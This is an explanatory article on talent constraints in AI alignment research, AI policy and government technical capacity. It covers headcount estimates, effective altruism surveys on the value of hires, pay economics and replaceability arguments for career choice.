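# Talent constraints in AI policy, government technical capacity and alignment research

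## Three kinds of work and the people who do them

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A small number of people, inside and outside those companies, work on keeping the systems safe and on what governments should do about them. Employers in this field complain that they cannot find the people they need, while applicants complain about a lack of jobs. Funders and career advisers disagree about where a capable newcomer would be most useful. The debate about "talent constraints" grew out of these complaints and covers three kinds of work that need rather different people.

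Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. AI policy work is the research, drafting, advice and advocacy that shape laws, rules and official decisions on AI. Government technical capacity is a government's own ability to test, understand and judge AI systems, which requires staff, computing power and access to the models.

Alignment researchers who work on "unlearning" try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished language model without changing the rest, because training a new model without that material is slow and expensive. For example, they might remove virology that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Some hope to remove habits such as deception in the same way. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to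 50 full-time people work on unlearning.

Most of the job is writing code and running experiments. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, gave eight outside firms a three-day sample of this work. The firms had to extend an existing unlearning algorithm so that it removed material in stages, integrate the result into an evaluation codebase, send daily updates, and hand over the code with a write-up. Three firms earned a full recommendation and two a conditional one. Even the good firms preferred to have someone else, such as a senior alignment researcher, set the goal and direct the research.

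A policy researcher may write no code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives governments a survey of the evidence on AI risks. A writer on a project like that has to read the research on, say, AI-assisted hacking, decide which findings are sound, and explain them to an official with no technical training. Other people in AI policy draft bill text for a legislator, or lobby against it.

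Government technical capacity depends on people such as the testers at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's office for testing advanced AI, and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its counterpart in the US Commerce Department. They get access to a company's model and try to find out whether it would help a user break into a computer network or build a weapon. Much of this work resembles an alignment researcher's, but the results go to officials who would otherwise have to rely on the company's own claims.

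### Who employs them and who pays

The paper by Clare and colleagues has 33 authors, whose affiliations give a fair picture of who employs people in AI policy. Fourteen list a university. Others work at think tanks (the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Demos), nonprofit research groups (the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research) or public research bodies such as France's Inria. Two are independent. None lists a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind), but those companies also employ policy staff and are among the largest single employers of alignment researchers. Legislatures hire aides, and agencies hire testers and rule-writers.

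Investors and customers pay for the safety teams at companies. Arb Research names Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank among OpenAI's backers, and Amazon and Google among Anthropic's. Taxpayers pay the testers, the legislative aides and a good share of the academics. The British and Canadian institutes also use public money to fund unlearning research outside government.

Nonprofits depend mostly on philanthropy, and one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. It also paid for the review by Arb Research and the study by Schons and colleagues, so it has funded a fair part of the evidence on the field's size. That is relevant when a study it funded concludes that the field needs more people, though it is no reason to discard the numbers.

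### Counting heads

Nobody keeps a register of these people. The most detailed public headcount comes from Stephen McAleese, who published counts in 2022 and September 2025. He listed every organisation he could find, guessed how many of its people worked on AI safety from its team page, LinkedIn presence and recent output, and added up the results. He counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. His "technical" category covers alignment research and neighbouring work such as testing models and defending them against misuse, and his "non-technical" category covers policy, governance and advocacy.

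| | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the two totals | Yearly growth McAleese fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| All | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | none given |

The growth rates between totals are compounded annually over three years. The technical count doubled, which is growth of about 26% a year, and the non-technical count rose fivefold, or about 71% a year. McAleese got his rates by fitting a curve to his estimates for every year since 2010, and he thought a straight line suited the non-technical data well.

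On the technical side, the gap between 26% and 21% comes from how McAleese filled in the earlier years. In 2025 he assumed that each organisation had always had its present number of staff. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010, when the company had only just started. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower than it was, and he has conceded that his figure for 2015 is too high. The doubling mostly holds up, because about 240 of the technical FTEs on his 2025 list work at organisations founded in 2023 or later. These include UK AISI (50), the model-testing nonprofit METR (31) and Goodfire (29), a company that studies the inner workings of models. The list has some errors, but they don't change the overall result much. For example, Apart Research, which runs research programmes for newcomers, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs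 and with 40, until a reader noticed.

The 71% is harder to interpret because McAleese set out to count researchers in 2022, while his 2025 list also includes campaigners at PauseAI (20 FTEs), grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy (15) and civil servants at the European AI Office (50). The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with broad interests in AI and society, rose from a central estimate of 4 in the first count to 25 in the second. Someone who works there estimates that perhaps a quarter of the 25 work on the risks of very advanced AI.

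The founding dates on the list allow a rough check of the growth rate. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 195 of the 489 non-technical FTEs in his table. The other 294 are at organisations that already existed in 2022, when he counted 100 in all. If those older organisations had hired nobody in three years, the true 2022 figure would have been about 294, and growth since then about 18% a year. They did hire, so the real rate is higher, but his fitted 30% looks much more believable than 71%.

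McAleese's count missed some academics. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10, and pointed out that many people who work on safety at universities don't use the label or belong to a safety organisation. The same researcher noted that many Chinese groups were missing. The list also leaves out the Carnegie Endowment, Demos and all legislatures, so an aide who spends all year on an AI bill does not count. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years always go up and suggested that he might be undercounting the present by 50 to 100%, which would put the 2025 total between 1,650 and 2,200. His changed assumption about staffing explains some of that pattern, but nothing in his method rules out a total in that range.

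A second estimate exists for the 2022 baseline, but it offers less support than it seems to. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2023) estimated 400 FTEs, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. "Existential risk" here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Hilton excluded people who were still training for such work and people whose work affects the risk only indirectly.

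The figure of 400 is the rounded sum of two geometric means, each taken from three estimates. The estimates for technical work were 196, 580 and 267, which give about 312, and those for governance were 151, 100 and 81, which give about 107. The third estimate in each set is McAleese's own 2022 count, slightly rearranged, so Hilton's total of 400 is not fully independent of McAleese's. The other two estimates for technical work differ by a factor of three. Hilton also gave a very uncertain estimate of 800 people in supporting roles. The 400 replaced a figure of 300 published a few weeks earlier, and Hilton was clear that the estimate had improved and the number of researchers had not changed much. A growth rate calculated from two such totals would therefore mix revisions to the estimates with actual hiring.

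No one seems to have published a comparable organisation-by-organisation count for 2026. One is needed because fellowships (paid, time-limited placements for newcomers) expect to graduate more people in 2026 than McAleese's total for 2025. The closest substitute, Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg opinion column from March, covers only companies. It estimates that some 370 people, or 3.4% of staff, focus on safety, but does not define a safety role. Other reporting put safety staff at roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Six months earlier, McAleese had put OpenAI at 15 technical and 10 policy FTEs. OpenAI surely did not hire 175 safety staff in half a year, so the two figures must cover different sets of jobs.

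### Who belongs

Counts of AI safety researchers differ mostly because they define the work differently. Arb Research includes only technical work intended to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects, which excludes work on misuse and policy. By that definition, the safety teams at five large AI companies make up from under 1% to under 5% of staff.

But the same companies also employ people in "post-training", the stage at which developers tune a finished model's behaviour by rewarding the outputs they like. This work gets models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It fits the definition of alignment research quite well, but it is also ordinary product development. Arb Research puts the number of people doing it at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". Including them would nearly double McAleese's technical count.

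Counting published papers provides a check on the headcounts that doesn't depend on a list of organisations. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences and found 34 on safety in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences also grew, but safety's share of accepted papers still rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. The number of safety papers grew eightfold between 2023 and 2025, far faster than any of the headcounts. Some of that growth probably comes from machine-learning researchers at universities and companies who took up safety topics without joining a safety organisation, and whom McAleese's method misses.

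Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted authors at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 9,634 whose papers used safety terms and no ethics terms. Only 1,233 of them had published two or more such papers. The other 87% had published one, so it would be a stretch to call most of these authors safety researchers. But 1,233 is too low a count of those who publish on safety regularly, because a single ethics term was enough to move an author into a "mixed" group, which included 2,328 authors with at least two papers. The total including ethics researchers is 20,690.

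Whether to include them is a real dispute. Silva argues that the usual definition of safety, with its focus on catastrophe, pushes racial discrimination by AI systems out into "ethics", and reports that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities. Anyone who accepts that argument should start from a literature about three times as large. A reader who cares only about the catastrophic cases faces the opposite problem. The papers on controlling untrustworthy models, on models that scheme or deceive, on tests for dangerous capabilities and on biological risk come to 28 in all. (Plenty of work on those subjects appears in company reports and on research forums, which Silva did not count, so 28 understates it.)

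McAleese's two-way split also doesn't show government technical capacity separately. He puts UK AISI's technical staff in the technical list and its policy staff in the non-technical list, along with the European AI Office and CAISI. Together the three bodies have about 135 FTEs, or one in eight of his total.

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives the broadest and vaguest current headcount, "only a few thousand people" focused on the most important challenges from AI. The same organisation's early 2023 figure of 400 covered only direct work on existential risk, so the difference between the two isn't a fair measure of growth.

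Even the generous totals are small compared with the industry. Schons and colleagues put Anthropic's staff at 2,000, nearly twice as many people as McAleese found in the whole field in 2025. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or about 78% a year. Company totals exaggerate the gap in research because many of these employees work in sales. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related roles had risen within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. The share of conference papers is probably a fairer guide to the balance of research effort, and about one paper in sixteen was on safety in 2025.

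Almost none of these counts include technically able people at consulting firms. Schons and colleagues searched for strong machine-learning researchers among the 3.27 million employees of 403 such firms by applying keyword filters and language models to LinkedIn profiles. Their central estimate was 1,121 people, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The interval is wide because their classifier wrongly flags about 7% of unqualified profiles, which would mean some 240,000 false hits among 3.27 million people. The estimate therefore depends heavily on their prior assumption about how rare such researchers are. Using keywords alone, the same procedure found only nine machine-learning researchers at Anthropic. If the central estimate is roughly right, consulting firms employ nearly twice as many people with the technical skills for alignment research as McAleese found doing technical safety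 work in 2025.

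## What it means for a field to be short of people

Employers in alignment research can be right that they face a shortage of people, but only in a fairly narrow sense. The complaint is strange if consulting firms employ about a thousand people with the technical skills for the work, because many of these employers have money and their job adverts attract hundreds of applicants. Much of the argument since 2015 comes from people who used or understood "shortage" in a broader sense.

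### One vacancy, 300 applicants and no hire

A field has a talent constraint when one more suitable person would add more than the money for that person's job would add if spent elsewhere. This definition compares only the next person with the next dollar, so neither the size of the field nor the number of applicants is enough to determine whether it has one.

Suppose a nonprofit with $2 million in the bank advertises a research post at $100,000 a year and gets 300 applications. It tests the applicants, narrows them to 15 finalists, and concludes that each would do work as useful to it as a donation of about $150,000 a year. But a manager would have to spend a tenth of the week supervising the new person, and could otherwise use that time for work worth $100,000 a year. Salary and supervision would together cost $200,000 a year, more than the new person's work is worth, so the nonprofit hires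 nobody.

The nonprofit is still short of talent, even with 300 applicants. It would gladly hire someone whose work was worth $400,000, but none of the applicants fits that description. Such a person would add $300,000 after subtracting the value of the manager's time, while the $100,000 salary would do perhaps $100,000 of good as a grant to another charity.

The $100,000 price of the manager's time is a purely illustrative figure from 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019). Its version of the example ignores salaries and compares three candidates whose work is worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000. Subtracting the manager's time leaves net contributions of $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the runner-up but contributes five times as much on net, so a sensible employer may turn away people who would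 do a decent job.

Changing one number gives the nonprofit a different problem. If a manager had time to spare, and that time was worth only $20,000, all 15 finalists would be worth hiring, so the original shortage was of supervision. If someone worth $400,000 to the nonprofit exists but won't come for less than $180,000, the problem is pay, and the nonprofit should probably pay that much. If only four people applied because few people saw the advert, it has a shortage of applicants. If the post stands empty for two months while a good candidate works out a notice period, it simply has a vacancy.

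A funding constraint, conversely, means that suitable people are available but the money to employ them is not. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an organisation with ten staff and less than $1 million a year that can't afford to hire any of the several suitable people who write to ask about work. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and most of the early debate about talent took place within it.

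### From funding gaps to talent gaps

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made the original case in the organization's article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). Todd thought too many people in the movement were "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The movement had started by asking how to spend money well, so its members looked for causes that lacked money and found them. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had picked the Against Malaria Foundation because a few staff there could put millions of dollars to use. Anyone who generalizes from that charity will conclude that most people should donate.

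Todd calls a cause short of a type of talent if hiring one more person who has it would create much more progress than extra funding equal to their salary. AI safety was one of his examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had added about $1 million, which it thought enough to cover the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other rich funders who wanted to pay for safety research but saw too few people able to do it. This is decent evidence that money was not the main limit in 2015. But Todd also reported that some funders held back because they doubted anyone could make progress on the problem, and more researchers of the usual kind would not have reassured them.

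He did not think every cause was like this. Vegan advocacy groups, for example, had plenty of keen volunteers and no money to hire them.

Todd's definition compares a worker's value with a salary but leaves out the supervisor's time, which was half the cost in the example above. This omission caused much of the later confusion.

Todd suggested measuring the shortage by asking leaders how they would trade money against hires. 80,000 Hours had asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two professors named figures in the millions.

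### What a recent hire is worth

80,000 Hours then put a similar question to leaders of effective altruist organisations, mostly at a yearly meeting in Oakland. After a less extensive survey in 2016, it published fuller results in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). There were 38 participants in 2017 and 37 in 2018, and most worked at grantmakers, charity evaluators and research institutes. The 2018 group included one person each from OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment group.

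Respondents had to name the sum that would make up for a typical recent hire doing no work, for them or anyone else, for three years.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $0.5 million to $19 million | $0.38 million to $20 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

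Between 23 and 27 people answered each question. The means are not much use, since dropping a single 2017 answer cut the mean for a senior hire from $7.6 million to $3.6 million, which implies that somebody answered about $100 million. The median for a senior hire tripled in a year, but 80,000 Hours still described the results as very similar, which is reasonable given so few answers and such a wide spread. The wording had also changed. In 2017 leaders imagined that the person had become available three years later, and in 2018 they imagined a current colleague stopping work, which is easier to picture and probably more painful.

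Leaders' answers to simpler questions also showed a greater need for talent than for money, but the gap was much smaller than the dollar figures suggest. In 2017 the median leader expected to do 28% more good with twice the funding and 40% more with twice the pool of applicants. In 2018 leaders rated their organisations 2.8 out of 4 for talent constraint and 1.5 for funding constraint.

In the 2018 survey, eighteen people also said what Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a particular kind of job. The median was $2.5 million both for someone able to do technical safety research at a leading lab and for someone able to get a senior AI-related security post in the US government. Leaders also picked the skills that would be most needed over five years. Twenty-three chose government and policy experts for the movement as a whole, but only seven chose them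 for their own organisation. Many were therefore reporting a shortage at other organisations, where they weren't hiring and may have known little about the applicants.

Critics objected to the question about recent hires, and 80,000 Hours agreed with many of them. Leaders were valuing people they had already found, tested and trained, whereas an applicant is still an unknown. 80,000 Hours made this distinction in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), and the person who wrote the question conceded in the comments that the framing was probably a mistake. It is less clear that the distinction explains the size of the figures. Another commenter guessed that finding a junior hire takes a month of senior time, worth five months of junior time. That is 14% of the hire's time over three years (5/36), which would lower the 2018 junior median only to about $390,000. The guess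 omits training and hires who don't work out, so the true reduction is larger, though probably not ten times larger.

Easy fundraising may distort the answers more. An organisation that can raise whatever it needs has little use for another $1 million, so it would want a huge sum to give up even a fairly ordinary employee. Its leader could pass the money to a needier cause, but 80,000 Hours suspected that few leaders thought of this when they answered. A high figure may therefore reflect an organisation with more money than it can use well, which makes the figure a poor guide for someone who could donate elsewhere.

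Most respondents also answered on instinct after a couple of minutes, and some had seen the previous year's results. By May 2019, 80,000 Hours was telling readers that the figures could well be wrong and should not play a major part in anyone's career decision.

A redesigned question produced much smaller numbers. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 people, mostly from organisations that run and fund the movement, valued candidates in an ordinary hiring round. On average, they valued hiring the first choice instead of the second at $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. They valued hiring the first choice instead of leaving the post empty at an average of $272,222 and $1.45 million, respectively. The median value of a second-choice junior candidate was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities judged to be close to the cost of employing one.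 If that is right, the typical second choice for a junior post is in much the same position as the 15 finalists in the example.

### How the phrase misled applicants

By October 2018, a commenter on *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018) was using the term "EA talent paradox" to describe how organisations needed talent while many people in the EA movement could not get jobs at them. Another commenter, replying to 80,000 Hours on the forum, imagined a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that the movement wants good people, gives up a promising career and becomes a "perennial applicant".

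80,000 Hours responded in November 2018 with *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, a list of nine misconceptions. Its main correction was that fields lack specific skills and are rarely short of talent in general. For AI, it listed machine-learning researchers who could open up new lines of work, people able to run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff, researchers who could bring order to strategic questions that nobody had yet framed well, and policy experts with the standing to get influential government jobs. All of them also had to know and care about the long-term risks. A narrower profile makes a post harder to fill because fewer people fit it, so a reported shortage is, if anything, a sign that a given reader will not get the job.

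According to the same list, an organisation can be short of both people and money, or of neither. It can lack both if it has a simple plan that needs many expensive staff with a rare skill, and neither if its managers have no spare capacity or it has run out of good ideas. A typical hiring round takes between 1% and 10% of applicants, so even an employer keen enough to take three times its usual share would reject at least 70% of them.

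*After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) is a first-person account of applying for 20 positions without receiving an offer. The applicant had ranked 16th among roughly 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applications took about 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and four of the employers paid for some of that time. Applying to one research programme in Oxford took 50 hours. The Center for Health Security, a biosecurity group at Johns Hopkins University, interviewed the applicant and then decided to hire nobody. The applicant took the effective altruism movement's message to be "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people".

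A record like this is not unusual at the acceptance rates 80,000 Hours gave. The applicant dropped out of three of the 20 processes. If each of the other 17 independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of no offer was 0.95 to the power of 17, or about 42%. At 10% each it was about 17%, and at 1% about 84%. So the account gives little reason to doubt the applicant's ability. It does show that a well-informed and capable reader took the phrase "talent constrained" as an invitation to apply. It can't show that alignment research had enough people, because hardly any of the jobs involved AI, and most were in operations, grantmaking, biosecurity or general research.

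Weeks later, *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019) offered another explanation, that the movement had billions of dollars and plenty of able people looking for work but lacked the staff to judge which people and projects deserved the money. This explanation fits the example well. Suppose one of the 15 finalists would do work worth $400,000, but the nonprofit can't tell which. A finalist picked at random would do work worth about $167,000 on average, less than the $200,000 cost, so the nonprofit still hires nobody, even though the person it needs has applied.

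The evidence that grantmakers lacked the capacity to vet projects was thin, though. One new project had approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision for lack of capacity. Another project reached the interview stage before learning that the grantmaker didn't have the expertise to assess it. But the manager of a fund for movement-building projects replied that the fund had received fewer applications than expected and had time to assess more. It had funded about a quarter of them, and about half were clearly not good enough. A year later it was still getting only about 12 applications per round. The manager thought movement building lacked mentoring and active efforts to get projects started. So vetting capacity probably limited some funders and not others, which is roughly what 80,000 Hours had come to believe about shortages in general.

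In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a notice to its 2015, 2017 and 2018 articles warning that the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion. It also had a stricter definition for people who still wanted to use the term. An organisation is talent constrained if a person who could take an important job there would typically contribute more to the organisation by taking the job than by earning to give. This definition makes clear which two options to compare, but the result depends on how much the person could earn, so the same job can meet it when the candidate is a philosopher but not when the candidate is a successful trader.

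Probably the most useful replacement for the general claim of a shortage came from a commenter in the forum discussion of the 2018 survey, who split the claim by level of experience. The commenter said employers would hire almost anyone who could already lead a research group or run an organisation's operations, because such people need little supervision, but there would never be enough junior posts for all the good applicants. The commenter suggested that employers describe the exact person they would always hire and publish the number of applicants per place for junior posts. "We would take any philosopher with a publication record in this area" and "we get twelve applicants for each junior post" can both be true of one employer, and an applicant can act on either.

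The general phrase is still in use despite all this. The July 2025 forum post *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* called for the movement to reconsider it. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) wrote that new roles each seem to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials, and took this as a sign that the important roles get filled. That doesn't follow, because a field can have 300 applicants for a role and still be severely short of people. But Nick's figures are a better guide to an applicant's chances than the leaders' statements about the value of their last hire.

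### Would higher pay end the shortage?

In the textbook labour market, employers who can't find staff raise pay until enough people apply or train, so a shortage lasts for years only if somebody is holding pay down. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints*, Vipul Naik raised this possibility early in the debate. Jon Behar later argued that the effective altruism movement should treat hiring as a matter of supply and demand and compete for staff. On this view, an organisation is short of talent only if it offers competitive pay and still can't hire.

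Raising pay to attract one new employee can cost far more than that person's salary if existing staff get the same raise. 80,000 Hours considered an employer with ten staff who each earn $100,000, for a total wage bill of $1 million. Suppose an eleventh person will come only for 10% more, and fairness means that everyone's pay rises to match. The wage bill becomes 11 × $110,000, or $1.21 million, so hiring that person costs the employer an extra $210,000.

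By economists' general formula, one more hire costs about w(1 + 1/ε), where w is the current salary and a 1% rise in pay brings in ε% more staff. In the example ε is 1, so the cost is about twice the salary. One leader in the 2017 survey guessed that a 50% rise would bring in about 10% more hires, which makes ε 0.2. Ten staff on $100,000 would become eleven on $150,000, at an extra cost of $650,000. The same leader expected existing staff to become 5% to 10% more productive, which adds another half to one person's work. Each extra person's work would still cost at least $325,000. This is only one person's guess, but it shows how an employer can want more people and have money, yet not raise pay.

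This departs less from economics than it may seem to. In a review of employers' power over wages, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) trace a low ε to three sources: the effort of job searching, workers' different preferences among employers, and the concentration of jobs in a few firms. All three seem likely in a small field whose workers care a great deal about the mission. Roussille and Scuderi (2026) point out that employers in such markets can pay workers less than their work brings in. A lasting gap between a hire's value and salary is therefore normal and does not show that the employer has made a mistake.

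If existing staff would expect to be paid as much as a new hire, the definition of a talent constraint has to include their raises in "the money for that person's job." The nonprofit in the first example could attract a $400,000 person for $180,000. But if it already has ten people on $100,000 who would all expect the same salary, the hire would cost another $800,000 a year in raises.

Employers can pay some staff more than others, and companies often do. Several leaders in 2017 chose not to because they expected resentment among existing staff, which is a reasonable worry. Governments often have less choice because they have fixed pay scales. Todd observed in 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* that academic labs effectively pay their best researchers the same as the rest, so one more excellent researcher is worth far more to a lab than their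 salary.

Todd replied to the pay objection in 2015 that alignment research takes years to learn and that few people were interested in it. That is a good explanation for a shortage of a few years, but a weaker one for a longer shortage, because higher pay in 2015 would have drawn more people into training and they would have finished long ago.

In a footnote, he also made an argument about trust. If a donor hires ordinary computer scientists who don't care about the risks from AI, the donor can't easily tell from day to day whether they are making progress, and the scientists may struggle to guess which questions matter to the donor. Money then buys little, and only people who share the donor's aims are worth hiring. This argument is strongest for jobs in which someone has to choose the research direction, and much less convincing for work with a clear specification. In the unlearning trial,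 for instance, several outside firms did good work once someone else had set the goal.

Some employers went further and treated low pay as a filter. One leader in 2017 doubted that higher salaries would help because "the most suitable candidates are also the most altruistic ones". But low pay also filters out people with children, debts or parents to support, however committed they are. Unpaid tests have the same effect. A commenter on the 2019 account had spent at least 220 hours on changing career, which was possible because they had more than $10,000 in savings and parents who would have taken them back in. Open Philanthropy paid applicants for its remote tests partly for this reason.

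Low pay is not a good explanation for why junior applicants were rejected. Hundreds of people applied for junior posts at the existing pay, so a higher salary would mostly have attracted more applicants, though the best of them might have been stronger. Pay is more likely to matter for experienced managers, policy experts and machine-learning researchers, who have more to lose by moving. 80,000 Hours accepted that an organisation struggling to fill a particular role should seriously consider paying more. But its reports on the 2017 and 2018 surveys do not compare salaries with what the same people could have earned elsewhere, so it is impossible to tell how much higher pay would have reduced the shortage.

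## How much difference one more person makes

Someone who gets a job in alignment research or AI policy has usually beaten other capable applicants, one of whom would probably have done much the same work. The new hire's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if they take the job and what would have happened otherwise. It depends heavily on replaceability, which is how close someone else would have come to doing the job as well.

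### The simple argument

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) describes Sophie, a hypothetical graduate who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity in a poor country. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire someone else. That person might save nine lives a week, in which case Sophie would save only one additional life a week by taking the job.

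The same reasoning applies to a research post. If the best applicant's work is worth 100 units a year and the runner-up's is worth 90, the best applicant adds 10. This assumes that the employer would otherwise hire the runner-up, who would do nothing useful without the job.

MacAskill used the argument to recommend earning to give. In his example, Sophie could take a job that pays $150,000 and donate $100,000, enough to pay two charity workers. Whoever took that job in her place would probably donate very little. He guessed that a typical graduate could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one that would have hired her, and that half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened without her. On those guesses, earning to give would make 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times as much difference as working for the charity.

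Replaceability accounts for only one of the factors of 2. Most of the 40 comes from the donor's freedom to pick a much better charity. The calculation also assumes that charities can turn money into suitable workers, which a donor can't count on in a field short of talent. It leaves out what the two funded workers would have done otherwise. MacAskill acknowledged in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than in his example.

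80,000 Hours taught the replaceability argument in its early years, then backed away from it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The argument shows only that people add less than they appear to, and half of a large impact is still large. The article also rejects "someone else would do it" as an excuse for harmful work, which is relevant to jobs at frontier AI companies. 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple version of the argument, which may have put people off good jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours itself. According to the forum post *Replaceability v contextualized worthiness*, many people still need a more careful account of the idea.

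### Following the displaced applicant

The runner-up for a job usually applies somewhere else. In the thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) criticised the "Simple Analysis" for comparing a worker only with their immediate replacement. Each person who moves displaces another, which Todd called the "Iteration Effect".

Suppose the field has three posts, and the newcomer would otherwise do nothing for it.

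| | Newcomer joins | Newcomer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | Newcomer, 100 | Runner-up, 90 |
| Post 2 | Runner-up, 80 | Third person, 72 |
| Post 3 | Third person, 60 | Fourth person, 55 |
| Total | 240 | 217 |

The newcomer adds 23 units, more than twice the gap of 10 in the first post. The fourth person leaves the field, and any useful work they do elsewhere should be added to the 23. But if the runner-up leaves the field to work at a bank, nobody else moves, and the newcomer adds only 10. A newcomer who could do work worth 30 elsewhere should turn down a job that adds 23.

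It is unclear how far a chain runs in practice. UCLA Anderson Review describes an economic model of recruiting in which rejected applicants move on to the next company, while the employers that pay the most and are best at judging applicants get everyone they want. If hiring works this way, a strong newcomer at a sought-after employer mostly helps less popular employers, which can then try to hire the runner-up.

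### When the employer would have hired nobody

80,000 Hours points out that an employer may be unable to find anyone else at the same salary, in which case the person who takes the job is "not replaceable at all". Even then, if that person's work does 100 units of good, and the salary and the manager's time would do 40 elsewhere, the hire adds only 60.

The reason a post would stay empty also matters. Suppose the best applicant is worth 100 and the runner-up 90, but the employer would rather leave the post empty than hire the runner-up. If that decision is sensible, a hire must cost more than 90, so the best applicant adds less than 10. In general, the best applicant adds 100 minus the runner-up's value or the cost of a hire, whichever is larger. An empty post is therefore a sign of high counterfactual impact only when the next applicant is much worse or doesn't exist. 80,000 Hours rightly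 advises applicants to ask what the employer would do without them, but they should also ask about the employer's reasons.

A chain can end at an empty post. If nobody else would have taken post 3 in the table, and a hire there costs 40, the third person adds 20 by filling it. The newcomer's total is then 10 + 8 + 20, or 38.

A good hire sometimes lets the employer take on more people. If the best applicant could supervise three juniors and the runner-up only one, and each junior adds 20 after costs, the difference between the two applicants grows from 10 to 50. This is probably the strongest reason to think senior people are hard to replace.

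80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* examines how many jobs are created when one more person enters a line of work. In the textbook model, an extra worker lowers pay very slightly, so employers create some jobs and some other workers leave for other industries. The expected number of new jobs is d/(d + s), where d is how strongly hiring responds to pay and s is how strongly the supply of workers does. This number is always between 0 and 1. If both respond equally, one entrant creates half a job on average.

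80,000 Hours guessed that one more person joining banking or consultancy adds less than 0.5 of a worker to the field, because workers there can easily go elsewhere. For charities, whose workers really want to be there, it guessed perhaps 0.5 to 1. The figure is close to 0 where the number of places is fixed, as in British medical training, and close to 1 for a very specialised employer that hires anyone above a certain standard. These are informed guesses, since economists have measured very few individual industries.

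One more applicant for junior posts in AI safety seems to add close to 0 jobs, because each post gets hundreds of applicants and pay clearly isn't falling until everyone has a job. The same is true of a government office with a fixed headcount. For someone able to lead a research team, the number may be close to 1. An average for the whole field would therefore be of little use to someone deciding whether to apply.

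### How much better the best applicant is

The example of 100 and 90 assumes a fairly small gap at the top. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulates randomly drawn applicants to test how the gap changes as more people apply.

If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants soon levels out at around 0.3 standard deviations as more people apply. The gap keeps growing if ability is distributed more like income, which is closer to log-normal, with a few people many times above the typical level. 80,000 Hours concluded that even when a job is very competitive, its top candidate can be hard to replace.

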